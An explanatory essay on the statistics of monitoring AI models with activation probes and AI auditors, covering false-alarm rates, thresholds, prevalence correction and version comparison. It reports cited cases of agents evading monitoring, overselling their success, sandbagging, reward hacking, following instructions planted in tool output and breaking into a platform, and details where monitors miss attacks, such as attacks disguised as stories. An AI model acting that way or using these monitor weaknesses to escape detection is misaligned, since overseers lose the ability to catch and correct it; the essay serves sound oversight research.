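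There is some direct evidence on how often they do. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used language-model judges to look for misbehaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, AI agents severely evaded monitoring in 1.9 per cent of sessions and severely oversold their success in 1.8 per cent. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the figures were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent. So two groups of people doing broadly similar work can have base rates that differ by a factor of 20 or more, and an alarm that is mostly right for one group can be mostly wrong for the other. (These are rates of bad behaviour, and nobody has a comparable figure here for bad preferences.)

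### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is to have a more careful monitor re-examine the alarms. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the real ones and 1 per cent of the false ones. In the example of a million conversations, this leaves about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are real. The second check also discards about ten problem cases the probe had caught.

This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 false alarms come from novelists writing convincing villains, and the second check wrongly flags all of them too. If it also keeps 1 per cent of the other false alarms, about 1,090 remain, and only 7 per cent of the remaining alarms are real. Testing the second check on ordinary conversations wouldn't reveal the problem, because these 1,000 conversations are only 0.1 per cent of a million. The developer has to test it on the probe's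 false alarms.

Anthropic has built a system of this kind to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which a linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token can't set off the probe. If the score passes a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

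When this system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second model, and the final refusal rate was 0.05 per cent. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. A probe that flags so many exchanges would be useless as an alarm, but it can work as a filter because each flag only triggers a check by the second model.

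The 0.05 per cent includes correct refusals, so the share of traffic wrongly refused was lower. But many refusals can still be wrong when real attempts are rare. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were a real attempt to get dangerous information, at most 100 of the 500 refusals per million exchanges could be correct. The evidence that the system catches attacks comes from people paid to break it, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This result is impressive, but it doesn't give a detection rate for ordinary users.

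Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the probe makes different mistakes from monitors that read text. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. They chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights worked about as well for the combination that included the probe. A bigger limitation here is that the comparison covered only attacks. It suggests that the two kinds of monitor miss different attacks, but they could still raise false alarms about the same novelists.

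### How errors vary with the input

A single false-alarm rate can hide large differences between kinds of conversation. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for cyber misuse on several kinds of harmless and harmful prompt. The probe they selected is nonlinear. It runs each token's activations through a small neural network, takes a weighted average of the results within short windows of text, and then takes the highest average. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text.

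| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that an AI disguised as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

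The selected probe did about as well on short attacks as the text monitor, which takes much more compute, but it missed twice as many of the disguised ones. A plain linear probe that averages over all tokens did far worse on long prompts, missing 99 per cent of attacks.

Even the selected probe would be a poor alarm on its own. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were a short attack and all the others were short ordinary prompts, the probe would raise about 91 real alarms and 7,000 false ones per million prompts. This is one reason to let the probe decide only the clear cases and send the rest to a larger model.

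A preference monitor's equivalent of the harmless security questions would be conversations in which the model does something that only resembles the task it shouldn't like, such as writing the leaflet that teaches pensioners to spot phishing. Testing with only recipes and homework as the ordinary cases would make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is.

### What corrected accuracy does to detection

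To see how much a probe's accuracy affects its usefulness as an alarm, assume again that the scores of ordinary and problem cases follow bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart, so that the AUROC is Φ(d/√2). A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent puts the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the centre of the ordinary cases, so

detection rate = Φ(d − 2.326)

For an AUROC of 0.845, d/√2 is 1.015, because Φ(1.015) is 0.845, so d is 1.436. The average problem case is then 0.89 standard deviations below the threshold, so the detection rate is Φ(−0.89), or 19 per cent.

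The table applies this to some of the accuracies reported for preference probes, treating each as if it were an AUROC. The last column assumes that 1 conversation in 10,000 is a problem case.

| Source of the figure | Treated as AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms | False alarms per real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical excellent monitor | 0.99 | 83% | 120 |
| Kirin's evaluator, as first reported | 0.952 | 51% | 200 |
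| Kirin's linear probe, as first reported | 0.845 | 19% | 540 |
| Early Gemma task-choice probe | 0.77 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Kirin's evaluator, corrected | 0.647 | 4% | 2,700 |
| Kirin's linear probe, corrected | 0.615 | 3% | 3,600 |

Correcting the evaluator for its bias toward the reply in first place lowered its accuracy by about a third, from 95.2 to 64.7 per cent, and its estimated detection rate by more than nine-tenths. The detection rate falls faster because a strict threshold catches only the problem cases with the most extreme scores, and their share shrinks quickly as the two curves move closer together. Correcting for noisy labels raises the estimate slightly. If the linear probe's true accuracy is 73 per cent, it would detect about 7 per cent of problem cases instead of 3.

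The monitor with 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms would need an AUROC of about 0.9975, which is better than anything in the table. If the threshold were strict enough for half its alarms to be real, the excellent monitor, with an AUROC of 0.99, would catch only about 21 of the 100 problem cases.

These figures are illustrative, because accuracy on matched pairs differs from AUROC across conversations. Topic doesn't affect the comparison within Kirin's pairs, but an alarm has to compare conversations about different topics and would probably do worse. The Gemma probe's 77 per cent probably understates its AUROC, because close pairs lower it. Neither probe was tested on finding rare cases that a developer would object to.

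### How well the bell curves match real monitors

Researchers have measured detection at strict thresholds for several probes of properties other than preferences. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeats Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' experiment using linear probes to detect strategic deception, and gets matching results on Llama 3.3 70B. Gao tested a probe for high-stakes requests and another for whether a small Llama model is about to refuse. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, fitted probes to detect false claims in AI agents' reports to users on their own actions.

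| What the probe detects | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detected | Predicted from bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 | 1% | 87% | 58% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 47% |
| Upcoming refusals | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 52% |
| False claims by agents | 0.979 | 1% of turns | 19% | 71% |

The bell curves are a rough guide at best. The probe with the highest AUROC even has by far the lowest detection rate.

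The low figure for false claims is less bad than it looks. Zhang and colleagues had only 37 runs with a false claim. The probe caught seven at the strictest threshold, 21 when they allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of turns, and all 37 at 5 per cent, so most of the false claims scored just below that first threshold. But these false-alarm rates are per turn. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if errors on different turns are independent, a 1 per cent rate could mean false alarms in up to about 15 per cent of runs, and a 5 per cent rate in more than half. Unusually, the probe read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed transcripts written by Gemini models, which may explain some of its poor performance.

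Because an alarm uses only one threshold, it can make sense to fit the probe for that threshold instead of for AUROC. Gao tried this with the refusal probe by training it to rank cases well in the region with few false alarms. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow at most 10 per cent false alarms, detection rose from 78 to 81 per cent and the actual false-alarm rate fell from 8.7 to 6.7 per cent. The method isn't dependable, though, because a version aimed at 5 per cent false alarms detected only 57 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the ordinary probe.

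### Whether the threshold holds

A threshold can fail on new conversations even when the model hasn't changed. In another of Gao's tests, a Qwen agent read tool output containing planted malicious instructions, and the probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. Gao let the agent try each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the probe flagged any of the safe attempts. The main probe's threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 10 per cent, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7 per cent. A second version, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

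Hollinsworth and colleagues had a similar problem with some of their lie-detection probes. They set thresholds to flag 5 per cent of honest answers, then tested the probes on models that had been given an answer key and asked whether they would have answered the same way without it. On the larger models, one type of probe caught 53 to 97 per cent of lies and falsely flagged 0 to 7 per cent of honest answers. On two small models, that type and one other falsely flagged 20 to 97 per cent of honest answers.

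Even when the test conversations resemble the real ones, showing that false alarms are very rare takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m ordinary conversations. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is still above some limit α is (1 − α)^m, because all m conversations would have to miss the part of the curve above that limit. To bring this chance down to 5 per cent, the developer needs

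m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

A limit of 5 per cent requires 59 conversations, 1 per cent requires 299, and 0.0095 per cent requires about 31,500. The conversations have to be independent, so 20 turns from one conversation don't count as 20 independent cases. Gao's test on a web-browsing agent had only 23 independent ordinary cases, too few to support even a 10 per cent limit. The procedure therefore set no threshold and produced no false alarms, which Gao rightly did not count as a success.

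The developer also has to know that the ordinary conversations really are ordinary. MALT, a dataset from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents at work, including 8,229 that are presumed harmless but that nobody reviewed by hand. METR estimates that about 6 per cent of these 8,229 are mislabelled. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabelled ones and so appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6 per cent. METR avoids this by testing monitors only on transcripts that people have reviewed, but only 1,014 of those are harmless, far too few to confirm a rate of 0.0095 per cent.

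### AI auditors have the same problem

Replacing the probe with a strong language model that reads transcripts doesn't remove the problem. On MALT, METR's best text monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats at its task, and 0.91 for sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they caught 80 to 90 per cent of cases. Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging came from models that had been told to do it, so it may have been easier to spot than unprompted sandbagging.

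OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on what appears to be the same study, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real ones. An auditor that catches 98 per cent of problem cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other runs would produce that ratio if about 3 per cent of runs were problem cases. If only 1 run in 10,000 were a problem case, the same auditor would raise about 500 false alarms for each real one. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

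### What a miss and an alarm cost

Whether 100 false alarms per real one is too many depends on the loss from each kind of error. If handling each alarm causes a loss of c and missing a problem case causes a loss of m, an alarm is worth raising when the chance that it is real exceeds c/m. The developer should lower the threshold until the least convincing alarm just meets this condition.

For example, take a missed case that costs $10,000. If an alarm sends the conversation to a reviewer at a cost of $10, the least convincing alarm needs a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If it cuts the user off, and each cut-off costs $1,000 in lost business, it needs a 10 per cent chance. With bell-curve scores and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor that can detect 95 per cent at 1 per cent false alarms should have quite different thresholds in the two cases:

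| What an alarm triggers | Best false-alarm rate | Detected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $10 review | 0.5% | 92% | 1.8% |
| A $1,000 cut-off | 0.009% | 59% | 40% |

The costs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. A developer who only wants to know which conversations to read can accept more than 50 false alarms for each real one. A developer who acts on alarms automatically needs a false-alarm rate far lower than any preference probe has been shown to achieve.

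Reviews can also be expensive. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, it spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, according to Hall and Thompson. That is about $300 per transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At that rate, reviewing the 10,094 alarms from the million conversations would cost about $3 million. Ordinary chats are much shorter and would cost less to review, but alarms about long-running agents could cost closer to $300 each.

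Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate on attacks. This can still treat a missed attack as far worse than a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts are far more common than attacks. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were an attack, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point would add 9,999 false alarms per million prompts, while raising the miss rate by the same amount would add one missed attack. The ten-to-one weighting would then count one missed attack as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions only a twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary prompts, because they consider an occasional mistake there acceptable.

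Other projects set their limits differently. Gao required at least 80 per cent detection at false-alarm rates of both 5 and 10 per cent, which none of the four tests achieved, and says that 80 per cent is not the best threshold for every case. *PreAct-Bench* set limits on misses and precision, and Cunningham and colleagues calibrated many of their comparisons to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public set of chatbot conversations. A limit that makes sense for blocking weapons recipes does not necessarily suit a monitor of preferences. To set a limit for such a monitor, a developer would first have to decide how people should respond to an alarm.

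When an alarm monitors preferences, missing one conversation may matter fairly little. If retraining has made a model like phishing, the same preference will show up in many conversations, and the developer needs to confirm only a few of them to know that something is wrong. With 100 problem cases and independent errors, even a 3 per cent detection rate gives about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, although the reviewer would still have to find it among thousands of false alarms. But the errors may not be independent. A probe that doesn't work on the retrained model, as happened with the sadistic version of Qwen, could miss all 100 for the same reason.

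## What a weak probe can show about many conversations at once

Developers often need only to estimate how common a preference is, find out whether the latest training changed it, or decide which conversations staff should read first. A probe too inaccurate to flag individual conversations reliably can still help with these tasks, because some of its errors cancel out over thousands of conversations.

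### Which errors cancel

Suppose every score is off by a fixed amount b, plus a random amount with standard deviation s. The average over n independent conversations is then off by b, plus a random error with standard deviation s/√n. If s is 1 and b is 0.1, the standard deviation of the random error is 0.1 for 100 conversations and 0.01 for 10,000, while the fixed error stays at 0.1. Past a certain point, more conversations narrow the developer's confidence interval but barely bring the average closer to the true value.

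The random part shrinks more slowly when conversations resemble each other. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked models most questions in six paraphrases. Because answers to paraphrases tend to agree, the variance of a comparison was up to three times what it would have been with independent answers. In the worst case, 10,000 such answers give about the same precision as 3,300 independent ones.

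### Estimating how common a preference is

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Epidemiologists call the detection rate sensitivity, and one minus the false-alarm rate specificity. If a share π of conversations are problem cases, a monitor flags

flagged share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

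true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the flags that the monitor would raise if there were no problem cases. The denominator is the rate at which the monitor flags problem cases minus the rate at which it flags ordinary ones. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the flags contain no information about π.

A probe with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.70 wrongly flags three in ten ordinary conversations, but it can still give a useful estimate across many conversations. If it flags 34 per cent of 10,000 conversations, the estimated true share is (0.34 − 0.30)/(0.70 − 0.30), or 10 per cent. Sampling error in the flagged share is about 0.9 percentage points either way, which becomes 2.3 points after dividing by 0.40.

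It is only this good if the developer knows the specificity exactly:

| True specificity | Estimated share of problem cases |
|---|---|
| 0.72 | 14% |
| 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.68 | 5% |
| 0.66 | 0% |
| 0.64 | −6% |

Getting the specificity wrong by two points shifts the estimate by more than the sampling error. From the impossible value in the last row, the developer can at least tell that the assumed error rates don't fit the conversations.

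If the developer estimates sensitivity from m labelled problem cases and specificity from r labelled ordinary ones, the variance of the estimate is

[F(1 − F)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where F is the flagged share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. With 200 labelled cases of each kind, the margin of error in the example grows from 2.3 to about 15 points. Nearly all of the increase comes from the specificity, because most conversations are ordinary.

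*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the validation study, which included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected figure would have been nearly 6 per cent.

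### When counting directly is better

A developer who can label 1,000 conversations could estimate the share directly from a random sample, without the probe. If the true share is 10 per cent, the estimate will be within about 1.9 percentage points. If the developer instead uses the 1,000 labels to measure the 0.70 probe's error rates, then runs the probe on unlabelled conversations to estimate the share, the margin is about 7 points, even with unlimited unlabelled conversations.

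*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition for when the correction works better than direct counting. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and higher when problem cases are rare. None of the seven language-model judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of people's votes between chatbot replies, met this condition.

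Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the estimator with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the labelled sample and uses the monitor's flags to adjust it. They prove that prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate from the same labels. But their formula for a tuned version implies that the 0.70 probe would lower the variance of the direct count by only about 6 per cent, while a monitor with 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms would lower it by about 85 per cent.

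So a weak probe is a poor way to estimate the share of problem cases once. It is more attractive if one set of labels can be used for many months. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays unbiased when problem cases become more or less common, as long as the probe's error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. But error rates do shift between personas and versions of a model, so the developer needs fresh labelled cases from the conversations they are monitoring.

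Researchers already use the correction for automated judges. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts on Chatbot Arena gave biased win rates for all six models they examined, and that the correction brought the average bias close to zero. *AuAu* (2026), which audits language models for authoritarian leanings, corrects its judge's figures the same way and includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates in its margins of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the error rates are the same across all of them.

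### Comparing two versions of a model

A comparison is easier than an absolute estimate. If the monitor has the same error rates on both versions, the false alarms cancel:

change in flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in true share

If the 0.70 probe flags 34 per cent of 10,000 conversations with the old version and 36 per cent with the new one, the true share has risen by about 5 points, give or take 3.3. Even a developer who doesn't know the error rates can tell the direction of the change, as long as the probe is better than chance. Detecting such changes is probably the best use for a weak probe.

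The cancellation fails if the update changes the probe's error rates. Suppose the preference hasn't changed but specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.68. The flagged share rises by 1.8 points, which looks like a rise of 4.5 points in problem cases. Shire and Kim found that updates to real models caused much larger changes.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions, with Mistral Large judging their answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge assessed Qwen's answers much more reliably than Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points.

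Refitting the probe for each version creates another difficulty. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to play each of 30 personas and fitted probes for truth to the original and to every persona. These are the average scores over the same 14,400 statements:

| | Probe fitted to the original | Probes fitted to the personas |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | −1.32 |
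| Persona models | −1.24 | −1.61 |

Both kinds of probe show a similar fall from the original model to the personas (0.35 and 0.29), which is good evidence that the model changed. But a developer who compared the old probe on the original model with the new probes on the personas would see a fall of 0.72, more than half of which comes from changing the probe. Running both kinds of probe on both the original model and the personas separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the probe.

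### Tracking a model's character during training

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the same idea to character traits. Each vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that these vectors can detect behaviour changes caused by fine-tuning.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extended this approach to seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking. For each trait, they gave a model five prompts that express it and five that contradict it, each with 30 questions, and took the difference between the two average activations as the direction d. They then fine-tuned the model and saved a copy every ten steps. For each copy they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured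 the shift

(average now − average before training)·d

A nonlinear model predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts, and the monitor flagged a copy if the predicted rate was above 6 per cent. Across 468 copies trained on data the monitor had not seen, it missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. In the paper's implementation, a single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7 per cent of the dangerous copies and wrongly flagged 25.5 per cent of the safe ones.

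These figures are excellent, but they come from models the monitor was calibrated on. Without recalibration, it missed every dangerous copy of a larger Qwen model. It also rarely gave advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it first flagged a copy at the same point as behavioural tests did, and in four it did so later. Its main advantage is that it takes fewer resources than running the tests at every step.

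Kaplan used Nghiem and colleagues' code on Qwen3.5-9B after training it on mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to questions about gaining resources or power were no worse than after training on correct advice alone. However, the power-seeking reading from its activations had moved 71 per cent as far as it did with entirely harmful advice. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower, so the change was real. The ordinary test had missed it, but both the activations and the test without reasoning showed it.

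But the readings also shifted after harmless training. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then moved it, without making the model's answers less acceptable. A developer who saw the reading move would need to compare it with a matched run on harmless data to know whether to worry. Training the same model twice with different random seeds also changed some readings by about 20 per cent of the full shift, while varying the test prompts changed them by only 1 to 3 per cent. Adding more prompts wouldn't reduce the variation between training runs.

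### Choosing what to read first

An error that raises every score equally doesn't affect a ranking. Suppose staff can read 200 of 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are problem cases. If the scores follow bell curves, reading the 200 with the highest scores would find roughly this many:

| How staff choose | Problem cases found |
|---|---|
| At random | 2 |
| Probe with an AUROC of 0.615 | 5 |
| Probe with an AUROC of 0.77 | 15 |
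| Probe with an AUROC of 0.99 | 85 |

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives a real example. When 2 per cent of cases were attacks, 7.6 per cent of the cases flagged by a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 were attacks. That makes the detector a poor alarm, but 7.6 per cent is nearly four times the rate in a random sample.

Ranking helps less when problem cases are very rare. If there were 100 among a million conversations, the 200 highest-scoring conversations reviewed each day would include an average of about 0.6 problem cases using the probe with an AUROC of 0.77, so reviewers would find one roughly every other day. They would also miss any kind of problem case that the probe always scores low. Reading some conversations at random guards against this. It also provides the labels that the Rogan–Gladen estimator needs, which the highest-scoring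 conversations can't provide because they are not typical of the rest.

### Rare, severe cases

One objection is that averages hide the cases that matter most. If a model helps plan an attack in one conversation out of a million, its average will still look reassuring.

Some of these cases are hidden only because the average is too broad. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no clear change in a score that combined seven aspects of behaviour (−2.6 points, interval −8.2 to +2.4), although the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. Separate averages for each kind of request would reveal a change like this, if the developer has thought of the right categories.

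Comparing two versions of a model with a weak probe won't help with a preference that appears in 1 conversation in 10,000, whatever the subject. The 0.70 probe flags 30 per cent of conversations when none are problem cases and 30.004 per cent when 1 in 10,000 is. Detecting that difference reliably would take about two billion conversations from each version, and a 0.004 percentage-point drop in specificity would look the same. A probe with 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms would still need about 18 million. OpenAI has the same problem with conversations that suggest psychosis or suicidal thinking. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the rates it reports for such rare events.

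A low count of flags doesn't show that defects are rare, either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that flagged nothing in one set of conversations with customer-facing agents, so the estimator had nothing to correct. For a judge that detects about a fifth of defects, a flagged share of 10 per cent could mean a true share of 29 to 56 per cent, depending on the judge's specificity.

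The objection therefore rules out using averages to stop a single harmful act, to find the few users who have prompted a model into a malicious persona, or to certify that a rare preference is absent. It matters little for checking whether retraining has broadly reversed a preference. If a model that never favoured harmful requests came to favour nearly all of them, the share flagged by the 0.70 probe would rise from 30 per cent to almost 70 per cent. A hundred harmful requests would be enough to detect the change, if the probe still worked on the retrained model.
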